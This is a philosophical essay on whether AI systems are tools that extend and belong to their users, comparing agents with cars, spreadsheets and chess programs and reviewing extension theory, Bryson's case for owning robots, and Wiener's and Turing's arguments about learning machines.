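# Is AI a Tool That Extends Its Users? The Analogy with Cars and Computers, and Its Limits for Systems That Reason

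## The question and the terms it needs

People have long explained technology as an extension of human powers, and the philosopher Philip Brey has developed this idea into a general thesis about artefacts. A car takes over walking, and a computer takes over calculation. An everyday argument about ownership follows: people hand work to machines, the machines do it on their behalf, and so the machines belong to them. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to fit this pattern, but some AI systems can now reason about many subjects and choose their own steps toward a goal. Such a system may not act for its user in the sense that a car does.

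A tool is something a person uses to achieve an end that they have set. The tool view is that AI, however capable, is a tool, so people set its ends, own it and are responsible for it. Green (2026), in *AI is our most powerful tool*, gives the popular version. Green worked as an engineer in the 1970s, when electronic calculators displaced the slide rule. The calculator could multiply, but it could not decide which bridge to build or whether the design was safe. An engineer who typed in the wrong figures got a wrong answer, even though the calculation was correct, and remained responsible for it. The machine added capability while people supplied purpose and judgment. Spreadsheets repeated this pattern, and Green thinks AI is repeating it too.

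*The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* (Crul, 2023) traces this picture to Aristotle, for whom a tree grows by a principle inside it, while an artefact such as a table has no purpose of its own and gets its form and purpose from a maker. The definition above differs from Aristotle's account because it places the purpose with the user. This difference hardly matters for a hammer, but it matters a good deal for AI, because the maker is usually a company that goes on shaping the product after the user has started work with it.

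The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued the opposing case at Davos in January 2026, in a talk reproduced in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to kill someone, whereas AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), argues from the meaning of the word "tool". A tool behaves predictably and has a user and an object that the user works on, as when a midwife uses an ultrasound machine, and Engen concludes that AI is something else. Both writers hold some form of the difference-in-kind view, which holds that a system with general reasoning is not merely a stronger tool, so conclusions drawn from cars and computers do not carry over to it.

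Harari's knife, which decides for itself whether to make lunch or commit murder, works better as a slogan than as a description. People give AI systems tasks rather than leaving them to choose what to do. But a task leaves many things unspecified, and how many depends on the kind of system that receives it.

A narrow system does one task or a small fixed set of tasks. A general reasoning system can work out how to do new tasks across most subjects, at about human level or above. The line between them is blurry, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality on a six-point scale, from no application to the whole range of human cognitive work. An AI agent is a model that uses software to pursue a goal someone gives it, acting step by step with little human direction. A general reasoning system need not be an agent, since it might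 only answer questions, and an agent can be narrow.

The word "agent" is used so loosely that a 2025 paper is titled *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science, two of which differ on whose goals an agent pursues. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 of a system that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge wrote two years later of computer systems that act "to meet their design objectives". An agent in Wooldridge's sense could be a tool, but one that pursues its own agenda would be hard to fit under the definition of a tool.

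### How an AI agent works

A present-day agent starts as a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that fix the strength of the connections between simple processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, developers pre-train the network by running billions or trillions of examples through it, mostly text in the case of a language model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. No programmer writes the rules that the finished model follows.

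The developer then trains the model further by reward. People rate its answers, or a program checks them where it can, such as for arithmetic or code, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored well more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, then settled on the coffee bean. Given the user's riddle, the model produced both the candidates and the order in which to try them.

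Fairly ordinary software turns such a model into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing programs:

1. The user types a request, such as adding a diagram to a project's README file.
2. Codex places the request at the end of a much longer prompt, which also holds general instructions, a list of the available software and a description of the folders that the agent may change.
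3. The model returns either a final message or a request to run some software, for instance a command that prints the README.
4. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
5. The third and fourth steps repeat until the model returns a message with no further request in it. Control then goes back to the user.

One turn of this kind can contain hundreds of requests. Engineers call the software that an agent runs "tools", a second sense of the word that can cause confusion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the first request. A chatbot that calls on a specialised medical agent is therefore a user, and it also has a user of its own.

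In Codex, the user makes the request and chooses the folder the agent works in. The user can also add standing instructions, connect other software and adjust when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI trains the model and writes the default instructions, and its server supplies a system message that takes priority over anything the user types. The model selects the commands and their order, and its output determines when the job counts as finished. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes the same division in office work, where a user asks a system to manage a meeting and the system breaks this into scheduling, an agenda, a transcript and follow-up.

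Some of the model's choices look like minor details but are important. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that an agent that adds a feature to a program also determines how long the feature keeps people's data, whether personal data goes into the logs, and whether blind people can use the new page with a screen reader. A developer then approves the finished code, but perhaps nobody made those choices deliberately, whereas Green's engineer typed in the wrong figures.

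Under an older test, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) takes from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning. By that test, the loop matters as much as the reasoning, because each command can bring back facts that neither OpenAI nor the user put in, and the next step depends on them.

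### Four machines compared

In the everyday argument, AI is just the latest in a series of machines, so it helps to compare an agent with some of the earlier ones.

| | Who sets the end | Who picks the steps | Range of tasks | Can the user foresee what it will do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The driver | The driver | Transport by road | Yes, short of a breakdown |
| Spreadsheet | The user | The user, by writing formulas | Anything that fits into formulas | Yes in principle, since each result follows from the formulas |
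| Chess program | Its maker; the user only starts a game | The program | One game | Not the moves, though every move will be legal and aimed at winning |
| AI agent | The user in outline, and the developer through training and instructions | Mostly the agent | Much of the work that people do at a computer | The general direction, but often not the steps or side effects |

No single column sets the agent apart. A chess program picks its own steps, often ones its makers could not have found, yet hardly anyone denies that it is a tool. A spreadsheet is also a tool, though it serves households, laboratories and banks. Engen's requirement of predictability looks too strict, since people use chess programs and dice because they cannot foresee the result.

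AI agents are new in combining unpredictable behavior with a wide range of tasks and access to real accounts. A chess program can surprise its users too, but the rules of chess limit its surprises to moves in a game. An agent has no such limit unless someone builds one, so an unexpected step might delete a file or send a letter.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that a machine can need very little supervision and still be narrow. They put both AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, at level 3 of 5 for autonomy, with Claude rated when it had software to use. On generality, AlphaGo got a 1 and Claude a 3. A Waymo self-driving car scored higher than either on autonomy, at 4, but only 2 on generality, because all it does is drive. The exact scores should carry little weight, because they are judgments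 rather than measurements and developers have long since replaced that version of Claude, but the overall pattern is more durable.

The Waymo also does not fit the simplest version of the car analogy, because its passenger names a destination and the car chooses the route and when to brake. If a self-driving taxi is still a tool, then choosing the steps is not enough to make an AI agent something other than a tool.

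The possibility that an AI system sets its own ends is harder to dismiss. The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goals describes a system that can generate its own goal structures without limit and interpret vague objectives. None of their four examples reaches it. That level combines two different abilities. An agent that fills in the gaps of a vague request is still working toward an end the user set, at least roughly, but one that came up with ends unconnected to any request would fall outside the definition of a tool. Experiments would have to establish whether present models do anything like this.

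### What it is, who owns it and who controls it

A hammer is clearly a tool, and the carpenter owns it, controls it and is responsible for the damage it does. With AI, these things are often not all true at once, although calling something a tool encourages people to assume that they always are.

Ownership is the legal right to use a thing, to sell it and to exclude others from it. Control is the practical ability to direct, correct and stop it. Someone who rents a car controls it for a week without owning it, so even with cars, "it works for me" does not imply "it is mine". Most people who use AI are in the renter's position, because they use a website or a programming interface to reach a model on a company's machines. The company can withdraw that model, whereas a manufacturer doesn't take back a power drill it has sold. In *AI is not "just a tool"*, a blog post written in anger at that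 phrase, the developer Brett Codes (2026) points out that programmers are paying for a product and that the company will retire the model they use today.

Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall the user's copy once it has been downloaded. The developer can also do little to monitor or stop what happens with that copy, whatever rights the licence reserves.

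The person who owns the computer and sets the task may also have only partial control over what the agent does. Bolin describes restrictions on which folders the agent may access, but these cover only the command-line software that comes with Codex. Any other software the user connects has to enforce its own limits.

A harder part of the same question is who answers for the result. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a "tool conception" on which officials use AI for fixed purposes and so keep their moral agency. It then lists obstacles to this: a few global companies supply the systems, the systems' inner workings are obscure, and developers, data suppliers, purchasers, users and overseers may all sit in different organisations. It fairly adds that people made similar complaints about government long before AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas*,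 an encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) states the general principle that technology takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. If that is right, the user is only one of several people whose purposes an AI system serves.

People can use either label, "tool" or "agent", as an excuse. Brett Codes complains that programmers call AI "just a tool" to avoid awkward questions about the industry behind it. At a conference covered in Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World*, Isam Faik, who studies digital innovation at Western University in Canada, warned that people who attribute agency to machines hand them power and blur who is accountable.

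Separating the questions shrinks some disagreements. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Its author had written to Shah that humans have goals and intentions while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah replied that this was correct about what AI is but might understate the practical stakes. A person can hold both that an agent is a tool and that its users neither own it nor control it very well.

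The questions are also separate in law. Harari asked the leaders at Davos whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities that can hold rights and duties, own property and face lawsuits in their own name. Companies already have that status even though they have owners.

A fourth question is whether an AI system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. This need not be answered first, because the comparison above concerns what a system does and who directs it, which one can observe without knowing whether the system has experiences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define agency without requiring human-like mental states. A robot, for example, can cross a room and do a complicated job there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Wissuchek and Zschech take a similar approach, partly because theories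 that base agency on desires and beliefs have trouble accounting for machines that visibly behave like agents. Consciousness alone does not prevent ownership under current law, since a company can own a horse, which most people believe is conscious. Evidence that an AI system could suffer would still matter a great deal to how people may treat it, and perhaps to whether anyone ought to own it.

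## The argument that technology extends people and so belongs to them

The everyday argument is that machines extend human powers and so belong to the people whose powers they extend. Since the 1870s, philosophers have debated whether machines do extend human powers. Whether they would therefore belong to those people has had less scrutiny, although most of the argument's problems are in that step.

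### From copied organs to added means

In *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Outlines of a Philosophy of Technology", 1877), the German philosopher Ernst Kapp held that people unconsciously project the form of their organs onto the things they make, so that a bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand a bowl, and the nerves telegraph cables. On his view, a tool that strengthens an organ had to take its shape from that organ. Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, gives fishing nets, books, lighters and aeroplanes as counterexamples, since none of them looks much like a body part. Comparing a fishing net to webbed fingers would be weak support for Kapp's claim, because any two things resemble each other in some respect.

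In *Understanding Media* (1964), the media theorist Marshall McLuhan dropped the claim about shape and kept one about function, that every technology amplifies or speeds up something the unaided body already does. The wheel is "feet in rotation", clothing is extra skin, and radio is a long-distance ear. McLuhan expected computers to extend even "consciousness", by which he seems to have meant creative and higher thought. Brey's counterexample is electric light, since no human organ gives off even a modest amount of light for a lamp to amplify. Explosives, electromagnets and roads are similar counterexamples. Saying that an ionizer and a hand both "transform matter" would be a weak defense of the theory, because a description that loose would fit almost anything.

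In *Hand's End* (1993), the philosopher David Rothenberg held that technology extends human intentions first and human faculties only second. He argued that it can extend only those faculties that people understand mechanically, which excludes judgment, morality and what he called "the sense of place". People now often ask language models for moral advice, so a follower of Rothenberg must either deny that the models exercise judgment or give up this limit. The requirement of mechanical understanding is also harder to defend now, because developers produced programs that write fluently by training networks on text, without first working out how people write.

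Brey has trouble seeing how an intention could be "extended", so he speaks of means instead. His version of the extension thesis is that people start out with their bodies and minds as the means of getting what they want, and artefacts add to those means. For example, a ladder or a long stick lets someone get an apple ten feet up a tree they can't climb. The added means don't have to resemble an organ, so the thesis covers electric light. It also covers wedding rings and banknotes, which work only because people agree on what they stand for.

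Steinert (2016), in *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology*, sorts theories that technology extends people into four groups, according to whether it extends the organism, the lived body and its senses, people's intentions and desires, or their faculties and capabilities. The stock example for the lived body is a blind man's cane. Once he is used to it, he feels the pavement through the cane and hardly notices the cane itself.

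A drawback of Brey's revision is that nearly anything useful now counts as an extension, which Brey accepts. A stone picked up in the woods can extend a person, and so can a trained ox or a hired worker.

The extension thesis also comes close to what Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), called the instrumental definition of technology, which holds that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. Heidegger thought this definition was correct for jet aircraft as well as hand tools, but that it missed something more important: modern technology leads people to see the world as a stock of resources ready for use, and a river, for example, as a supply of water power. The definition also leaves open whose ends a technology serves, which matters for the question of ownership.

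### Replacing an organ and working with it

When an artefact shares a function with a part of the body, Brey distinguishes three relations. A car replaces the legs, which do none of the carrying while someone drives. Clothing supplements the skin, which goes on protecting the body. A telescope enhances the eye, because the two together see farther than the eye alone. A megaphone likewise enhances the voice, which it needs in order to work, while a speech synthesizer replaces it.

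Brey groups the calculator with the telescope because the person and the machine do the sum together. The calculator needs a skilled user who knows which operations to perform and in what order. An AI agent such as Codex makes those choices itself. By Brey's test, then, an agent given a whole task is closer to a car than to a telescope, though a chatbot that a novelist argues with over a draft may be closer to a telescope.

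A car is also an extension, so none of this refutes the extension thesis. But much of the thesis's appeal comes from canes and telescopes, which feel like parts of the person using them in a way that a taxi doesn't. McLuhan used a harsher term, "self-amputation", for a machine taking over a human faculty.

### Minds that extend into notebooks and chatbots

The case for saying that a tool belongs to its user would look much stronger if the tool could become part of the user's mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some tools do. They begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Everyone would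 call this process thinking if it happened inside the head, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call it thinking because it happens on a screen.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Gertler, a critic of the argument, separates its claim about information processing from its claim about belief. One could grant that a calculator someone always carries is part of how that person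 processes information and still deny that any of a person's beliefs are in a notebook.

Four features of Otto's case make the notebook part of his mind, according to Clark and Chalmers:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

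They regard the fourth as arguable.

A chatbot on a phone can meet the first two conditions, but the others are harder to meet. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it, whereas a language model composes new sentences that the user has never endorsed and that may be false. A sensible user would not endorse them automatically. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting, a description that fits more people today.

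Later writers have tried to adjust the theory. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, applies the conditions of trust to interactions with AI and proposes maintainability as a further criterion. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) places work with generative AI somewhere between carrying out an intention and extending one's mind, and discusses the risk of users becoming alienated from what they create. Nyholm (2023) distinguishes the possibility that AI extends a person's mind from the possibility that it only enables the person to behave in "artificially intelligent ways". For example, a student who hands in an essay written by a model has produced something intelligent but has not necessarily become more intelligent.

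Clark does not think handing mental work to devices is good or bad in itself. According to New Scientist, he worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if they lose access to them, for example in a power cut. Otto could lose his notebook too, but a power cut could take these services from many people at the same time.

AI agents also cast doubt on Clark's claim, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, that the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. The claim is clearly true of Otto, but less clearly true of someone who types one sentence and leaves an agent to work for an hour. The paper challenges the claim and describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre of the system and people supply some of the parts, so the users extend the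 machine.

### Bryson's case for owning robots

Extension theories barely address ownership, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues for it directly. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she defines a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. Her central claim is that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots, and determine their goals either directly or indirectly, by specifying a robot's intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. She adds that no robot would exist if people had not decided to make it. She concludes that robots are servants, that it is right for people to own them, and that it would be wrong to let anyone think a robot is a person.

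Bryson cares about this mainly because she worries that otherwise lonely people might spend on a machine the time and money that other people need, and organisations might blame their equipment to avoid responsibility. Ordinarily the operator is responsible for the damage a tool does, or the manufacturer if it made the tool badly. She sees no reason to change that for a mobile gun that picks its own targets. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, which works well enough until a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport.

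Bryson offers the extended mind as a substitute for readers who dislike the idea of having servants. If a robot has no goals except those it takes on from its user, one can reasonably regard it as an extension of that user. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) later calls AI "a sort of mental prosthetic". This view depends on the robot having only its user's goals, and on what "determine" means in her central claim. A programmer who writes "keep the room at 20 degrees" has determined a thermostat's goal. A company that trains a network has also caused whatever tendencies the network ends up with, but it may not have chosen them or even know what they are.

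In the 2016 paper, Bryson argues that the decisions of machines that use neural networks or reinforcement learning can still be explained, because people understand the principles of optimisation behind them even when they cannot interpret the parts. She also argues that unexpected effects do not excuse the designer. If someone's dog or car kills a child, the owner is not guilty of murder but can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter.

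Bryson's argument persuasively shows that people should answer for trained systems, just as a dog owner answers for a bite the owner didn't plan. But the tool view also requires that people have set those systems' goals. The argument doesn't show this, and the dog example counts against it, since the dog had aims that its owner didn't give it.

### The argument in numbered steps

The everyday argument still needs something to connect extension with property, and John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) offers the best-known candidate. Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. Someone who mixes that labour with a thing nobody yet owns, by gathering acorns or ploughing waste land, makes it their property, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. With Locke's help the argument goes like this:

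1. Machines do work that people would otherwise have to do themselves.
2. Whatever does a person's work extends that person's powers.
3. An extension works on behalf of the person it extends, toward ends that this person has set.
4. People own their powers and their labour.
5. If people own their powers and labour, they also own whatever extends them.
6. So machines belong to the people who use them.

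The car should be the easy case, but Step 1 is true only of some trips. People would walk to the corner shop if cars did not exist, but hardly anyone would walk 400 miles to a wedding. The extension thesis supplies a better first step, that machines add to the means people have for getting what they want. Step 2 then holds, because a car plainly adds to the driver's means of travel.

Step 3 more or less holds for a driver alone on the road. But Brey points out that one artefact often serves several people at once. A seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from a payout. A pair of jeans covers the wearer's legs while the logo helps the manufacturer sell more jeans. A commercial chatbot is like the jeans, since it answers the user's question under instructions the developer wrote.

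Even if step 4 is true, it gives the driver no title to the car. The factory workers who built the car don't own it either, because they sold their labour for wages. Locke allowed for this, and counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as the master's property. The manufacturer owned the finished car, and the buyer owns it now because the buyer paid for it. The driver's labour can earn only what the driving produces. Someone who rents a cab for the day, for example, keeps the fares and returns the cab. Locke's reasoning therefore gives an AI user a much stronger claim to a report that a model helped to write than to the model itself.

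The argument fails at step 5, because whether a person owns a thing depends on how they acquired it, not on what it does for them. A stolen car extends the thief's powers just as it extended the owner's, but the thief still has to return it. A car that nobody has driven for thirty years still belongs to someone, even though it extends nobody's powers.

### What people can use without owning

The same point applies to minds, as Brey's own examples show. A landlord cannot work out how many pounds of rice to plant in his paddy fields, so he hires an expert to calculate it. Brey says that the expert then functions as an extension of the landlord's mental abilities, and that the workers hired to plant the rice extend his physical ones. The landlord may well own the rice they grow, but he does not own the expert. Clark and Chalmers go further and allow that a person's beliefs might partly reside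 in a secretary, an accountant or a waiter who remembers what the person likes to eat, but this would not give the person a property right in the waiter.

A defender of the everyday argument can answer that the expert and the waiter are people, and that nobody may own a person. Machines are not people, so they can be property, and whoever makes or buys one owns it. This is a good argument, and it is close to Bryson's. But it no longer depends on the idea of extension, since it would apply equally to a machine that extended nobody.

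The repaired argument shows that machines belong to somebody, whereas the original was meant to show that they belong to their users. Bryson's "we" makes this gap easy to miss. When she writes that "we" design, manufacture, own and operate robots, she could be describing one person who does all four, like a carpenter who makes her own mallet. With a language model, these roles are usually divided. One company trains the model, another may own the chips it runs on, an employer pays the subscription and an employee types the request. Almost none of the model's users own it, even though humanity as a whole does.

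Bryson thinks that robot owners should have access to their robot's program-level interface as well as the friendly one. Most people who rent a chatbot don't get program-level access. She also helped write the Principles of Robotics that a British research council adopted in 2011. Under the fifth principle, it should always be possible to find out who owns a robot, as it is with a car. That rule would be pointless if a robot's user were always its owner.

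McLuhan raised the same difficulty in the 1960s, when he was thinking mostly of radio and television. "Who owns your extended eyes?" he asked, and he warned that people who lease their eyes, ears and nerves to private companies would have no real rights left. *The ethics of extension*, from the future-of-work think tank Autonomy, makes the same point about phones. People extend their minds into devices that other parties own, monitor and in some ways manipulate, and those parties have their own interests.

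So extension doesn't make users the owners of a machine, but it may give them grounds for complaint against whoever does own it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious, morally, as interfering with the person. If Otto rented his notebook and the stationer rewrote a page overnight, Otto would lose more than a customer who gets the wrong rental car. The more closely an AI system fits the four conditions for an extended mind, the stronger this complaint becomes. The complaint supports limiting what owners may do, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually use the analogy with cars to argue.

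Extension also does not settle who is to blame. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue that an AI "extender" can expand what its user can do as a moral agent, but can also undermine the user's autonomy and so reduce their responsibility.

### Servants, slaves and persons

Without the argument from extension, the case for ownership depends heavily on the claim that machines are not persons, which Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves" puts provocatively. The philosopher David Gunkel has criticised what he calls "Slavery 2.0", the proposal to adapt Greek and Roman slave law to robots. Roman law appeals as a model because it treated slaves as property but still let them do business for their owners. In a passage from *Person, Thing, Robot* quoted in Smith's (2023) review, Gunkel objects that slavery belongs to a particular cultural norm, and that extending it to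 other cultures "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism". His concern is for people who would have to live with a revived legal category that their ancestors suffered under, so the objection applies whether or not robots can suffer.

Bryson had anticipated part of this. In the 2010 chapter, she says that by slaves she means "servants you own", not people you own. She later withdrew the word. In a blog post, she explains that she had assumed everyone agrees no human can be a slave, so the word would stress how far robots are from being human. She realized that nobody can use the word without invoking its history, and she stopped using the line in talks.

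That addresses the vocabulary better than the substance. A human servant is paid and can quit, and among humans only a slave has been a "servant you own". Bryson has to say that the phrase is harmless because there is nobody to wrong, just as there is nobody to wrong in owning a dishwasher. She thinks this is plainly true of present machines.

She places a duty on the builders of future robots. In the blog post she agrees that people should not own moral subjects, or beings to whom others have obligations. But people will in practice own whatever they manufacture, so she concludes that they should not manufacture moral subjects. She says builders should leave out fear of injury and longing for status. They should also back up each robot's memory, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. The 2016 paper complains that Gunkel overlooked this part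 of her view, in which builders protect robots by making sure they have nothing to lose.

In this reply, Bryson says that the modified clones of *Blade Runner* should never be slaves, although in the story a company manufactures them. So even on her view, making a thing is not enough to justify owning it, a point her 2010 chapter obscures. The thing must also lack whatever would make it a moral subject. Her rule covers what builders should avoid, but not what the rest of us should do if one of them breaks it, perhaps by accident. She finds no evidence that useful intelligence requires pain and social striving, but says that if anyone demonstrated that it did, people should stop and work out new laws before going on. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, had already doubted in 1960 that complete intelligence and complete subservience could go together.

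## The argument that reasoning makes a difference in kind

Wiener was attacking an assumption older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, the engine could work out a formula that nobody had worked out before, but only by following a series of operations that somebody already knew. If every machine depends on people for its method in this way, a computer is as plainly a tool as a slide rule.

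### Surprise and learning

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed a variant of Lovelace's claim, which holds that a machine can never surprise people. He answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", often because he had guessed at a voltage instead of calculating it. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlooked such surprises because they assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to a number not yet tried.

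*What got lost in translation* (2021) calls it peculiar that Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can originate something with the question of whether it can surprise someone. The criticism is fair, since a roulette wheel can surprise people without originating anything.

Turing's remarks on learning answer Lovelace more directly. He proposed programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make the preceding behaviour more or less likely. His own attempt to teach a machine this way had little success. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. A teacher can recognise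 a good answer without knowing how to produce one, and developers who train language models by reward are in much the same position.

### Wiener's checkers machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many drew from it, that a machine made by people must remain under their control because they could interfere or change its policy at any time.

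His evidence came from checkers programs developed at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives each legal move a score, such as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each f measures a feature of the resulting position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and each w is a fixed weight for how much that feature matters. The program plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to go through the record of past games and work out which weights would have fitted the wins best. It then plays with the new weights, so a trick that used to beat it may stop working. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it, though it remained clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that these machines escape their makers' "completely effective control".

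The word "completely" matters, because the programmer could still switch the machine off and had chosen both the features and the aim of winning. But once the program played better than he did, he could not correct it move by move, since he could no longer reliably tell a bad move from a good one that he didn't understand.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He had not changed his mind two decades later, when he drafted comments accusing Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981).

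Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because Samuel was explaining where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was asking whether people can understand and correct the machine in time. Samuel's account also fits his own program better than it fits a language model. If he listed mobility as a feature, a heavy weight on mobility was recognisably a development of his idea. Nobody decides what each weight in a neural network should stand for, so it is a big stretch to call every resulting tendency a "subsidiary intention" of the company that trained it.

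### Speed, literal wishes and the clever slave

Wiener granted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that understanding may take much longer than the machine takes to act, so criticism may come too late to be useful. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Control also depends on information. Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

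None of this requires a machine with a will. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery at work kills his son. Wiener wrote that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

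Wiener's doubt about subservience comes from a passage on slavery, a practice he thought self-contradictory as well as cruel. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but Wiener wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions.

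The Greek slave in the example had wishes of his own and also knew more than his master. Bryson would answer that builders can leave a slave's wishes out of a machine, but that doesn't address the difference in knowledge. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's advice mostly follows it, even if the surgeon wants only what is best for the patient. An owner could come to depend on a machine in the same way, even if the machine had no wishes of its own. Wiener's sentence is too strong as a general law, but it is hard to direct the details of work when whoever is doing it understands it much better than you do.

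### Four differences that people often merge

Arguments that AI differs in kind from earlier tools tend not to distinguish four properties. Generality means that one system can do most tasks. Choice of means is the system's freedom to choose the steps toward a goal the user sets. Opacity is the user's inability to foresee or check those steps. Substitution means that the system can also do the work of directing it, such as planning the job and judging the result. A car has almost none of these properties, but companies and trained dogs have some.

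| | Conventional car | Company | Trained dog | AI agent based on a general reasoning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | No | Yes, if it hires the right people | Slight | Yes, for work on a computer |
| Choice of means | No | Yes | Yes, within its training | Yes |
| Opacity | Little, since a mechanic can check it | Considerable to outsiders, though staff can explain | Partial | Considerable, even to its developer |
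| Substitution | No | Yes, but people do the directing | No | Yes, for much of the work |

Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, points out that machines have often replaced human thought with something that does not think at all. People probably once made toast by holding bread near a fire and watching it. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time. A rabbit-shaped mould likewise replaces a chocolate carver's knowledge of rabbits. Grace argues that building an inflexible device for a recurring problem is worthwhile because it frees flexible human intelligence for other things. A general reasoning system has flexible intelligence of its own, so it may be able to do those other things too. Earlier automation therefore gives little reason to expect that there will always be thinking left for people to do.

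Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that any existing system is general and classes language models with chess programs as domain-specific. He points out, for example, that an image generator cannot do regression analysis. But an agent that writes and runs programs can both do regression analysis and produce images. The philosopher Christian List notes that other researchers already count the most advanced language models as early general intelligence, because they handle many subjects and languages as well as images and sound. A company can be even more general because it can hire people from almost any trade.

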